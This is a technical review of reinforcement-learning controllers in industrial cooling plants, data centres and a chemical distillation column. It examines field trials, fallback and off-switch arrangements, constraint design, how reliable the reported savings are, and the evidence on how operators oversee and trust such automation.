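Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting its effects until it can no longer do so. Suppose the feed to a vessel slowly increases and the controller opens the drain valve by 2 percentage points a minute, from 50% to fully open. The level stays at 80% for those 25 minutes, so an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong. A warning when the valve passes 80% open would come after 15 minutes, before the level has moved. A learned controller that moves several valves at once could hide a fault even better, so its screen should show how much of each valve's range is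 left.

All of these warnings depend on accurate measurements. At Texas City, a warning based on the rate of rise could have sounded during the night filling, but not later in the morning, when the reading fell while the tower kept filling. A trip at 95% on the same transmitter would have acted during the night filling, but it would also have stopped most of the 19 earlier start-ups, because the level went beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of them. The crew would have needed either a different way to start the tower or a way to bypass the trip. Protection of this kind needs its own sensor, and managers have to keep normal operation away from the trip limit.

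If the operator's response time plus the plant's is still longer than the time between warning and trip, the first action has to be automatic. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested that operators could gain time with a response they have practised until it needs little thought. In the example, cutting the feed when the level reaches 92% halves the rate of rise, so the operator has 12 minutes before the trip, instead of 6, to find out what went wrong.

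## A field trial on two cooling plants

A plant's existing conventional controller is the obvious fallback for a learned one. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems, kept the existing controllers ready as fallbacks when they tested reinforcement learning on two working chiller plants. One plant cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other cools a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the learned controller used about 9% less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13% less at the other.

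### From advice to control at Google

The method came from Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the system could save as much energy without the manual work. Its successor sends settings to the plant every five minutes. At that pace, an advisory system would give operators 288 recommendations a day.

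Operators could leave automatic mode at any time, and the plant then returned smoothly to its older rules. Each setting also had to fall within two sets of limits, one that operators defined for the learned controller and one in the local control system.

Gamble and Gao report savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They compare the plants with their own past performance, so changes in equipment, weather or load could explain part of the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier Google figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The trial with Trane used a much better comparison.

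### Between two conventional layers

A chiller cools the water that circulates through a building. A second loop of water carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. The conventional controller, called the sequence of operations, is a set of rules that determines which equipment runs and at what setpoints. PID loops then keep the machines at those setpoints. In a chiller, for example, a PID loop adjusts the compressor speed until the water leaving the chiller reaches its setpoint temperature, as Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*.

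The learned controller replaced the sequence and left the PID loops unchanged. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements, which the developers had picked from 176, and it could set 12 quantities. At one site these included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the flow in the condenser loop, and the numbers of pumps, towers and chillers in use.

Choosing how many chillers to run was difficult because each chiller was allowed to switch on and off at most once every two hours. The learned controller would have had to predict two hours ahead, compared with only 5 to 15 minutes for the other settings. Luo and colleagues therefore gave this decision to rules they wrote from expert advice and past data. The learned controller then chose the remaining settings for that number of chillers, so it worked between two conventional layers, with the rules above it and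 PID loops below.

### A hundred thousand candidates every five minutes

The controller has no network that outputs an action directly. It searches through possible actions and predicts what each would do.

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on actions. Most are close to the present settings, and a few are further away.
2. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements will reach. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce. Their average is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$.
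3. The controller removes any combination for which a measurement might pass its upper limit $u$, and keeps those with

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\le u$$

4. In 95% of cases it picks the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy use. In the other 5% it explores, which means that it picks at random but favours combinations with a low $\mu_E-\sigma_E$.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and three combinations are left after the first step.

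| Combination | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | Usual choice, at 405 |
| B | 385 ± 30 kW | 44.2 ± 0.4°F | 415, but 355 when exploring |
| C | 380 ± 5 kW | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | Removed, because 45.2 is above 45 |

Uncertainty counts against B in normal operation but in its favour during exploration, because trying B would teach the networks more. The controller makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them, so when an operator sees the plant make an odd move, the purpose may have been to collect data. Chervonyi and colleagues say developers have to negotiate this exploration with each facility, which usually wants the controller to start saving energy sooner. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training in a simulator instead, which is more cautious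 because learning on a live system could let servers overheat.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and had less than a year of records from the conventional sequence. As in HOFLON's simulated start-ups, the recorded actions varied too little, because fixed rules had kept many settings the same. The researchers eventually discarded these records and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the conventional sequence. Each day added about 300 examples, and they retrained the networks daily.

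### Limits that managers had never written down

Facility managers could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone write them as mathematical inequalities. After many discussions with the managers and Trane, the developers arrived at 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements.

Limits on actions are easy to enforce because the controller can check a setpoint before sending it. For limits on measurements, the controller has to rely on predictions, so nobody could guarantee that the measurements would stay within them. The managers could tolerate small violations, but the developers found it very hard to get them to quantify how bad a violation was. The developers therefore couldn't use a simple penalty in the reward, which is one reason for the filter in step 3.

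Some limits were complicated. One required a temperature $t_1$ to satisfy

$$t_1\le\min\left(h_3,\;3+\max\left(h_1,\;\min\left(l_1,\;l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\right)\right)\right)$$

where the other symbols are measurements or values that managers choose and may change. With invented numbers, the formula could describe a limit that depends on the outdoor temperature $o_1$. Let $l_1=50$, $h_1=44$, $l_2=60$, $h_2=80$ and $h_3=49$, all in °F. At 70°F outdoors the sloping part gives 47, adding 3 gives 50, and the cap lowers this to 49. At 85°F the limit is 47. A manager may know from experience that the water should be colder on hot days, but few would write the rule in this form or spot an error in it.

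At some steps, the limits together also ruled out every candidate action, so the controller produced none. The same conflict arose in the example of the steam valve at 55%, where no position satisfied both the range and the rate limit. The developers traced the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them.

They found other mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the conventional sequence had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The developers and Trane then relaxed the limits. Such a difference does not prove that a limit is too strict, because the conventional sequence may have been running the plant badly. Someone who knows the equipment still has to judge each case.

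The conventional sequence ran each plant by default. The plant accepted settings from the learned controller only after an operator of the building control system had turned a switch. Control returned to the sequence automatically if no permitted action remained or if the plant exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount. The developers and Trane could also end learned control whenever they were uneasy about its choices. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch again before the learned controller could resume.

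### Testing whether the networks had learned cause and effect

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well but were useless for control. Their predictions depended almost entirely on conditions such as weather and load and hardly changed when the developers changed the actions, so a controller could not use them to compare actions. A network can still predict accurately in this way if the actions in its training data rarely vary.

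The developers therefore wrote tests of cause and effect. With help from cooling experts and past data, they listed a few dozen relationships that the networks should reproduce. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), for example, two chillers use more power than one, while at 800 tons they use less. A test takes a recorded moment, changes one action and leaves everything else alone. It then compares the predicted change $\Delta_{pred}$ with the expected change $\Delta_{exp}$. The overall score is the average error

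$$\text{score}=\operatorname*{mean}_{r}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{|\Delta_{pred}-\Delta_{exp}|}{n_r}$$

over all relationships $r$ and recorded moments $d$, where $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. If turning off a chiller should save 40 kW, a network that predicts 5 kW is wrong by 35 kW, however accurate its forecast of total power.

This score became the main test for whether to deploy a new version. To improve it, the developers cut the number of inputs and used different inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error.

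These tests cover only what people already know about the plant. They can reveal that a network has failed to learn basic physics, but not that it is wrong about an unfamiliar combination of settings. They would also be a good way to involve operators, who may find it easier to say what should happen when a second chiller stops than to check 83 inequalities.

### Alternating days

Luo and colleagues switched between the two controllers every day so that changes in the weather would not skew the comparison. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran the plant on each day of the week once a fortnight. They dropped the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the results. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each band, and averaged the differences,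 weighted by the time spent in each band. The test at each site took three months. One ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August.

Few field tests are as careful as this one. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling in buildings and judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable savings estimates. Common problems were a simulated baseline, control of only part of a building, and tests shorter than a week. The more reliable tests on commercial buildings showed an average energy saving of 15%, so the savings at the two chiller plants are typical.

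The averaging could still overstate the learned controller's savings. For example, the controller might cut power from 300 to 255 kW in a cool band (15%) and from 800 to 776 kW in a hot band (3%). If the plant spends equal time in each, the average of the percentages is 9%, but total energy use falls by only 6.3%. Luo and colleagues report higher percentage savings in the bands with low loads. If they averaged the percentages, the plants' energy use fell by less than the headline figures.

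Heat stored in the buildings is another possible problem. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that its effects can last for several days, longer than the two hours that the trial excluded. If the learned controller left the buildings slightly warmer at midnight, the conventional sequence would have a higher load to meet the next day. The analysis would put those hours in a higher load band and not attribute the extra energy to the learned controller.

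Omitting the two hours makes the energy comparison cleaner, but it also matters to anyone interested in takeovers, because it removes the period when an operator would most want to know how the plant behaves.

### Where the savings came from

The learned controller saved the most energy in cool weather at low load. It saved less when the outdoor temperature and the load were high, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves few choices. Both tests took place between seasons, so a site with long, hot summers might save less over a year. The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as reasons, but all three changed over the same months, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

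The plant's measurements went outside their limits about as often under the learned controller as under the conventional sequence. Some limits were so tight that neither controller could stay within them. Luo and colleagues conclude that comfort was unaffected, on the grounds that the plant stayed within the managers' limits. This is indirect evidence of how comfortable people in the buildings were.

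Part of the saving came from colder water in the condenser loop. The cooling towers use more power to produce it, but the chillers save more than that. The conventional sequence kept the water temperature setpoint fixed. Engineers had tuned the sequence before the trial, so it was better than an average plant's, but a simple rule might have improved it further. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) found that, in a simulated plant, a rule based on outdoor conditions used 1.6% less energy than a fixed setpoint, while RL used 2.9% less. Even the RL saving was much smaller than the 9% in the field trial, so this setpoint alone probably does not explain the field results.

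The learned controller also compensated for differences between sensor readings. In one case, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. With the chiller setpoint at 45°F, the supply sensor read only 43°F. The learned controller raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F and saved energy.

This works if the chiller's sensor is the faulty one. If the supply sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F and too warm. The data alone do not show which sensor is wrong, and the accident in Nanjing began with a controller that relied on a false reading. Repairing the chiller's sensor could also cause trouble, because a setpoint of 47°F would then produce water at 47°F. The controller might be slow to adjust, since a day of new data would make up only about 3% of a month's training examples.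 Operators should see a standing correction like this on their screens, so that someone can check the sensors.

### What nobody measured

The trial shows that the whole package worked at two sites, but not which parts of it were necessary. To find out, the developers would have had to remove one part at a time and run each version through a range of weather, which they could not do in three months. The rules for how many chillers to run are an important example. People wrote them for the trial, and the conventional sequence made the same decision by its own method, so some of the saving may have come from better rules rather than from learning.

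Luo and colleagues did not measure the operators' workload, how well they understood the learned controller or how quickly they noticed its mistakes. They describe times when the plants returned to the conventional sequence but do not count them. They also show how much work specialists did to clean data, revise limits and find out why the plant had rejected the learned controller. A plant without help from DeepMind, Google and Trane would have to find such specialists elsewhere.

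### Field trials since then

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real plants has grown more slowly than the algorithms have advanced. It also finds that learned cooling controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger recent trials, in a commercial data centre in China. A learned controller worked at the lower level, directly setting the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. It learned from 15 to 20 months of past records and did not explore on the live plant. The data centre's operator let it control four units in a room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Units not yet handed over stayed on PID control, which limited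 the harm a bad policy could do early on.

Zhan and colleagues report that the learned controller cut the energy use of the server-room cooling units by 14–21%, with no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours. These savings do not include the chillers that supply the units' cold water. In the best case, the units' energy use fell from 4.32% to 3.40% of the servers' energy use. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could shift some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this over two days in each room and found no marked change in the water temperature or pump speed, but they do not give the chillers' energy use.

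Their comparison is also weaker than one that alternates the controllers from day to day. With all the units under control, the PID controller was tested in two daytime sessions in May, and the learned controller in a single run of one to just over two days in each room, in late October and November. A longer test compared two consecutive fortnights, but with only four units. They also tested parts of their method separately on a small rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, but there the learned controller chose a temperature setpoint instead of moving fans and valves. These tests therefore do not show which parts matter when it controls the fans and valves directly.

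*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful trial in the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The learned controller decided every three minutes how to run two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store, while local controllers handled the pumps and valves. The learned controller ran stably but did significantly worse than in the simulator it was trained in. The simulator's energy totals were off by 5–6% over two days, even after the developers had adjusted it to real data.

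The factory's fallback takes over when a storage tank leaves its temperature range, and the learned controller resumes as soon as the tank is back inside. Resuming automatically saves operators work. But if the learned controller caused the problem, it regains control without anyone investigating why, and may cause the problem again.

| | Two chiller plants | Data centre | Factory heating network |
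|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller sets | Setpoints and numbers of machines | Fan speeds and valves | Machines on or off, and setpoints |
| It learned from | The live plant | Past records | A simulator |
| Main treatment of limits | Removal of forbidden actions | Penalties in the reward | Penalties, a minimum running time and a fallback |
| Compared with | Conventional control on alternating days | PID control in other periods | Its own results in simulation |
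| Result | 9% and 13% less energy | 14–21% less energy in the server-room units | Stable, with a significant shortfall |

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these differences. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compared an old conventional controller, a modern conventional sequence and RL in field tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The modern sequence used 45% less energy than the old controller, and RL used 66% less. RL therefore used 38% less energy than the modern sequence, and a plant with the old controller could have got most of RL's savings by switching to the modern sequence.

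The later results, like the chiller trial, include little about operators. Zhan and colleagues did not study them. Lademann and colleagues treat operator acceptance as an open problem. They warn that operators may be slow to accept even a controller that performs well if it runs the plant very differently from the rules they know. A trial that alternates days with and without the learned controller would be a good place to study this, because the same operators work under both conditions. On both kinds of day, researchers could ask operators what they expect the plant to do next and time how long they take to notice a drifting sensor.

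## Learned controllers in long-running industrial use

The test on the two chiller plants lasted three months at each site, whereas a learned controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has been adjusting two valves on a distillation column for more than four years. It works at the lower level, sending its output straight to the valves. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when ENEOS Materials took it over, so the early reports carry JSR's name.

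The controller has to hold the liquid level steady and keep the product pure while heating the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018 (Yokogawa, 2022). It grew out of a method for training robots with many joints, as a Yokogawa consultant explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

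Dynamic policy programming, the core of the method, limits how much the policy changes at each update. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, describe a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies are identical and grows as they move apart. In its simplest form, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

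$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$. The solution multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the action's value:

$$\pi_{new}(a|s)\propto\pi_{old}(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

Suppose the policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability, and a few noisy samples give estimated values of 3 for opening and 1 for closing. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would open the valve every time. With $\eta=0.5$, this learner opens it 73% of the time. If the next samples reverse the two values, the probability returns to 50%, so a misleading batch of data does limited harm.

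The kernel part estimates the value of a new situation from its similarity to recorded ones, so the learner does not have to visit every combination of readings. The factorial part lets the learner consider each action separately. Two valves with five possible moves each give 25 combinations, but only ten individual moves. Ten such valves give about 9.8 million combinations, but only 50 individual moves. The split makes it harder to learn moves that work only in combination, such as increasing steam and reflux together.

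*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a close successor of FKDPP on a simulated chemical plant. The learned controller performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller, without a model of the plant. This is useful where nobody can build a good model, but it gives no reason to replace a model-based controller that works.

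### Three water tanks

Takami and colleagues tried the method on real equipment, without the factorial part because there was only one valve to control. Water flowed through three tanks in turn, and the controller had to bring the last one to a level of 30% by adjusting the flow into the first. Every two seconds it could leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. If $L$ is the level in the last tank, the reward was

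$$R=0.1\,(30-|L-30|)$$

Each trial began with the last tank empty and lasted 200 moves. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the results were compared with those of a PID controller.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings per move | Did not settle reliably | 26.56% |
| Learned, four sets of readings per move | 82 s | 31.36% |

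The learned controller needed several recent readings to handle the delay between the valve and the last tank. With those readings, it settled in less than half the time the PID controller took, but ended 1.4 percentage points above the target, whereas the PID controller's integral term removed nearly all of the error. The reward penalized this offset only lightly, by less than 5% of the maximum reward. The PID controller was also fairly easy to beat, because Takami and colleagues tuned it with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot.

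In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, says it trains in about 30 trials. On the tanks, 30 trials meant 6,000 valve moves. This is a small number for reinforcement learning, though the two-level controller for the simulated nitrogen plant learned in about 4,000 steps.

### From the simulator to the valves

At Yokkaichi, the companies went through four stages.

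1. Yokogawa built a simulator from the column's design information and trained the controller on it.
2. Engineers checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.
3. For six months the controller ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
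4. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks, and operators could switch the controller off.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the long advisory stage helped operators understand and trust the controller. It was also a better test than checking recommendations against old records, because operators carried them out in the plant. If advice came every 15 minutes, as often as operators used to adjust the valves, they saw about 17,500 recommendations in six months. Neither company has published how many the operators refused, or why. Those refusals would be the best available evidence of where the controller's recommendations differed from experienced operators' judgment.

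The advisory stage also left some of the controller's proposed moves untested on the column, because operators entered only the settings they accepted. In closed-loop mode the controller could make any move within its limits, including some that operators would have refused during the advisory stage.

The start of closed-loop mode made some operators nervous. According to Yokogawa, a member of the production team received several calls during the first 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant's staff describe the off switch as a simple safeguard, but operators who phone a colleague first evidently do not feel free to use it. The run was also a public demonstration supported by a government subsidy, which may have made them more reluctant to end it. A plant can avoid this doubt by telling operators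 in writing that they may stop the controller at any time without giving a reason.

When the learned controller is switched off, an operator has to adjust the valves by hand, as before, because the plant had failed to automate them by conventional means. The staff's phrase for this, "normal DCS operation", understates the work involved. When the controller was new, every operator on the team knew how to do this. After four years those skills may have faded, and newer staff may never have learned them. Neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa mentions regular manual practice.

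### Thirty-five days, a year, four years

The controller's first continuous run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa was slightly more cautious at the time, announcing that "basically, no human intervention was required". At one round of changes every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds in that period, so the controller took over a large amount of routine work.

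The plant then shut down for maintenance, and a revised version of the controller took over in April 2022. It ran for most of the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 Sakura had reported more than four years of operation through regular shutdowns, with no problems caused by the model.

The companies' accounts differ on how much the controller changed in that time. Yokogawa (2023) cites as evidence of robustness that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In the later interview, the plant's staff describe a new version after the shutdown in early 2022. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. The staff were also building another model to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and planned to return to the current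 one if the new one failed. The four years of use therefore show that a team can keep a learned controller working with occasional revisions, but are weaker evidence that one trained policy can run unchanged for that long.

### Forty per cent of what

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". The percentage may therefore apply to only part of the column's steam use, and it does not apply to the whole plant.

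The companies have not published how much steam the column used or how much of it went to maintaining the level, so outsiders cannot calculate the saving in tonnes or money. If, to use invented numbers, the column used 10 t/h and 2 t/h of that went to maintaining the level, a 40% saving would be 0.8 t/h, or 8% of the column's steam. If all 10 t/h counted as maintaining the level, the saving would be 4 t/h.

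People also tend to omit the footnote when they repeat the figure. In the Chemical Processing interview, Yokogawa's consultant describes the result as "almost up to a 40% cut in CO2" and attributes the column to a different company.

The announcement also leaves out which months of manual operation the baseline covers, how much feed the column processed and how much waste heat was available. Still, the controller probably saved a good deal of steam. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a 40% difference, especially over a full year, and a controller that continually adjusts both valves can run with a smaller safety margin than a busy operator. A comparison on alternating days, like the one at the chiller plants, would have given a much more reliable estimate of the savings.

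Claims about the operators have even less support. Yokogawa lists lower workload, less mental stress and better safety among the benefits, but gives no ratings, error counts or response times. The drop in workload is plausible because operators no longer enter the settings by hand. The safety benefit is harder to judge, because operators who make fewer manual entries have fewer chances to make a mistake but also get less practice. Useful figures would include how often operators have switched the controller off since 2022, how long they took to notice a fault while it was running, and how often manual control produced off-specification butadiene. The last figure is needed to tell whether a run with no off-specification product is an improvement.

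### What plants could buy by late 2026

Yokogawa began selling FKDPP in February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers that run beside the main control system. In November 2026 it made AI functions a standard part of CENTUM, its DCS, as announced in Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the learned controller runs as a block in the same field controllers that run the PID loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens. The plant evaluates the trained model before using it. These details need confirmation because they come from a machine-written news summary that no person checked before publication.

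Putting the learned controller among the ordinary loops should make it easier to connect and to switch off. It could also mislead operators if its block looks like a PID loop on the screen. Operators know roughly how a PID loop reacts to a rising level, but the learned controller at Yokkaichi surprised the operators there.

The new version also estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributed. Such an estimate can replace an analyser's reading while the analyser is out of service. But if the learned controller acts on the estimate and a temperature sensor drifts, both the estimate and the valve position may be wrong while the screen shows good product.

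Yokogawa has at least one larger installation, at an Aramco gas facility in Saudi Arabia. The company announced in October 2025 that several control agents were in service there. Le Fil IA reports savings of 10–15% in steam and solvent and about 5% in electricity, but these are early figures from before a detailed evaluation. The site is worth following because several learned controllers have to work together there, which could not be tested on the Yokkaichi column.

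Honeywell's Experion Cognition is aimed at abnormal situations. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The software makes recommendations and also takes some decisions on the operator's behalf to resolve problems before they grow. The launch claims leave unclear which problems it may handle alone and how an operator takes one back. Jim Masso, head of Honeywell's process automation business, spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but the reported result is "potential" for higher efficiency. Borouge still has to decide whether to extend the system.

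Honeywell expects the software to let operators take responsibility for more equipment and to help less experienced staff perform like veterans. When the software fails, however, operators with more units to watch and less experience have to take over. A plant that plans to reduce its staff because of the software should first test how the remaining operators manage without it.

At Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons, operators still make every decision. Evonik describes its assistant, COMPAS, as a fast copy of a detailed process simulation. To build it, engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results within a fraction of a second. COMPAS reads current measurements and recommends an efficient operating point on a dashboard. Training on simulated data avoids the main weakness of old plant records,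 which contain few unusual conditions, but any error in the simulation carries over into the advice.

Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and 8.8% lower CO₂ emissions in the first applications, at sites in Germany and Belgium. The figure of 9–18% savings is a forecast. The 6% is not directly comparable with the 40% at Yokkaichi because the two percentages have different denominators, and Evonik's saving could be larger in tonnes.

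| System | Who decides | What the operator can switch off | What the companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKDPP at Yokkaichi | The controller moves two valves | The controller, after which operators adjust the valves by hand | Four years of use and a 40% cut in one use of steam |
| CENTUM R7.02 | The AI block calculates the output | Presumably the block, like any other loop | A product on sale |
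| Experion Cognition | The operator for some decisions, the software for others | Not specified in the launch claims | A proof of concept and expected benefits |
| COMPAS | The operator | Nothing has to be switched off, since operators can ignore the advice | A 6% steam saving so far, with more expected |

### Operators who have worked with automation for years

None of these companies has published a study of its operators. Railway signalling is a partial substitute, because British signallers have shared their work with an automatic system for decades. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It follows programmed rules and does not learn.

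In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced signallers at work in four control centres. In each 90-minute session, a researcher noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. The rest went mostly on planning and communication. No signaller was away from their desk for more than three minutes.

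An average intervention took about 8 seconds, so 9% of the session amounts to roughly 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. Signallers set a route before the system could, or disabled the automation on one stretch of track, but rarely turned it off completely. These small corrections were an ordinary part of the work on the railway, although they would count as failures in a record like the 35-day run at Yokkaichi. A plant could similarly let an operator hold one valve for ten minutes while the controller keeps controlling the other, provided engineers have checked that the controller stays stable in that condition.

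The signallers also filled in a questionnaire, in which those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Earlier laboratory studies had found that reliability was the main source of trust, but Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding matters more once a system is reliable enough for daily use. The amount of monitoring had no clear connection with trust, so a manager cannot judge whether operators trust a controller by how closely they watch it.

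The high-intervention group had only five signallers and the low-intervention group only eight. Balfe and colleagues compared the groups' answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences, and they found nine, so there is probably a real pattern, though any single difference could be due to chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Signallers may intervene less because they understand the system, or they may feel they understand it because it seldom does anything they want to correct. One signaller behaved very differently in two sessions at the same desk, although trains were running smoothly both times.

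All the operators had worked with the system for at least five years, and its rules stayed the same long enough for them to learn. Operators may find a learned controller harder to get to know, particularly if engineers retrain it every year. With each new version, they should at least receive a list of situations in which it acts differently from the old one.

Clemmensen and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on people working within automated systems and interviewed industrial experts. They found systematic differences between how the papers treat trust, oversight and control and how the experts experience them, according to Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*. This suggests that plants should ask their own operators what oversight involves before adopting a design from the literature.

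Pereira and colleagues conclude from their survey that theory about people in automated systems has developed much faster than its validation in the field. They found no validated system that measures workers' condition, adapts the work to it and lets the workers respond. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of getting access to real plants, installing the instruments and recruiting enough people. Their survey mainly concerns factory issues such as scheduling and physical strain, so it applies only indirectly to control rooms. It also excludes company reports, so academic surveys of this kind would miss the Yokkaichi column. The companies' reports on the column don't include the measurements that researchers look for in such surveys.

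They argue that lists of how much each variable contributed make sense to data scientists but seldom help workers decide what to do. This applies to the new products. CENTUM's quality estimates come with such a list, but an operator would probably find it more useful to be told that the steam valve is closing because more waste heat has become available.

### Why the published cases look so good

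Companies seldom write about the projects they gave up. If a share $p$ of all projects lasts, and companies publish lasting projects with probability $a$ and abandoned ones with probability $b$, then the success rate among published cases is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose 100 plants try a learned controller and 30 keep it. If 20 of those 30 publish their results and only one of the other 70 does, readers see 20 successes in 21 cases, or 95%, when the true success rate is 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

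Selection also happens before a project starts. Sakura's team looked for a process with frequent manual work, a clear goal, useful data and a worthwhile saving, and avoided loops where PID or advanced control already worked well. This was good engineering and worth copying at other plants. But because the process was chosen this way, the result at Yokkaichi is weak evidence of how FKDPP would perform on an average loop.

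There is less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The announcements of 2022 and 2023, the interview with the plant's staff, the Chemical Processing podcast and the Control Global article all describe the same column, so they amount to one case. Nearly all of the information comes from the two companies that ran it.

Organisations with no controller to sell describe less advanced automation. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes a particle accelerator in the United States whose control system handles more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. Most of its automation still consists of PID loops, fixed scripts and settings that people change directly. Procedures that optimise the beam as they run have largely stayed in development, under expert supervision. A vendor would have had little reason to publish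 this account. However, it covers only one laboratory, and its staff had a reason to stress how much remained to be done because they were making the case for investment in AI.

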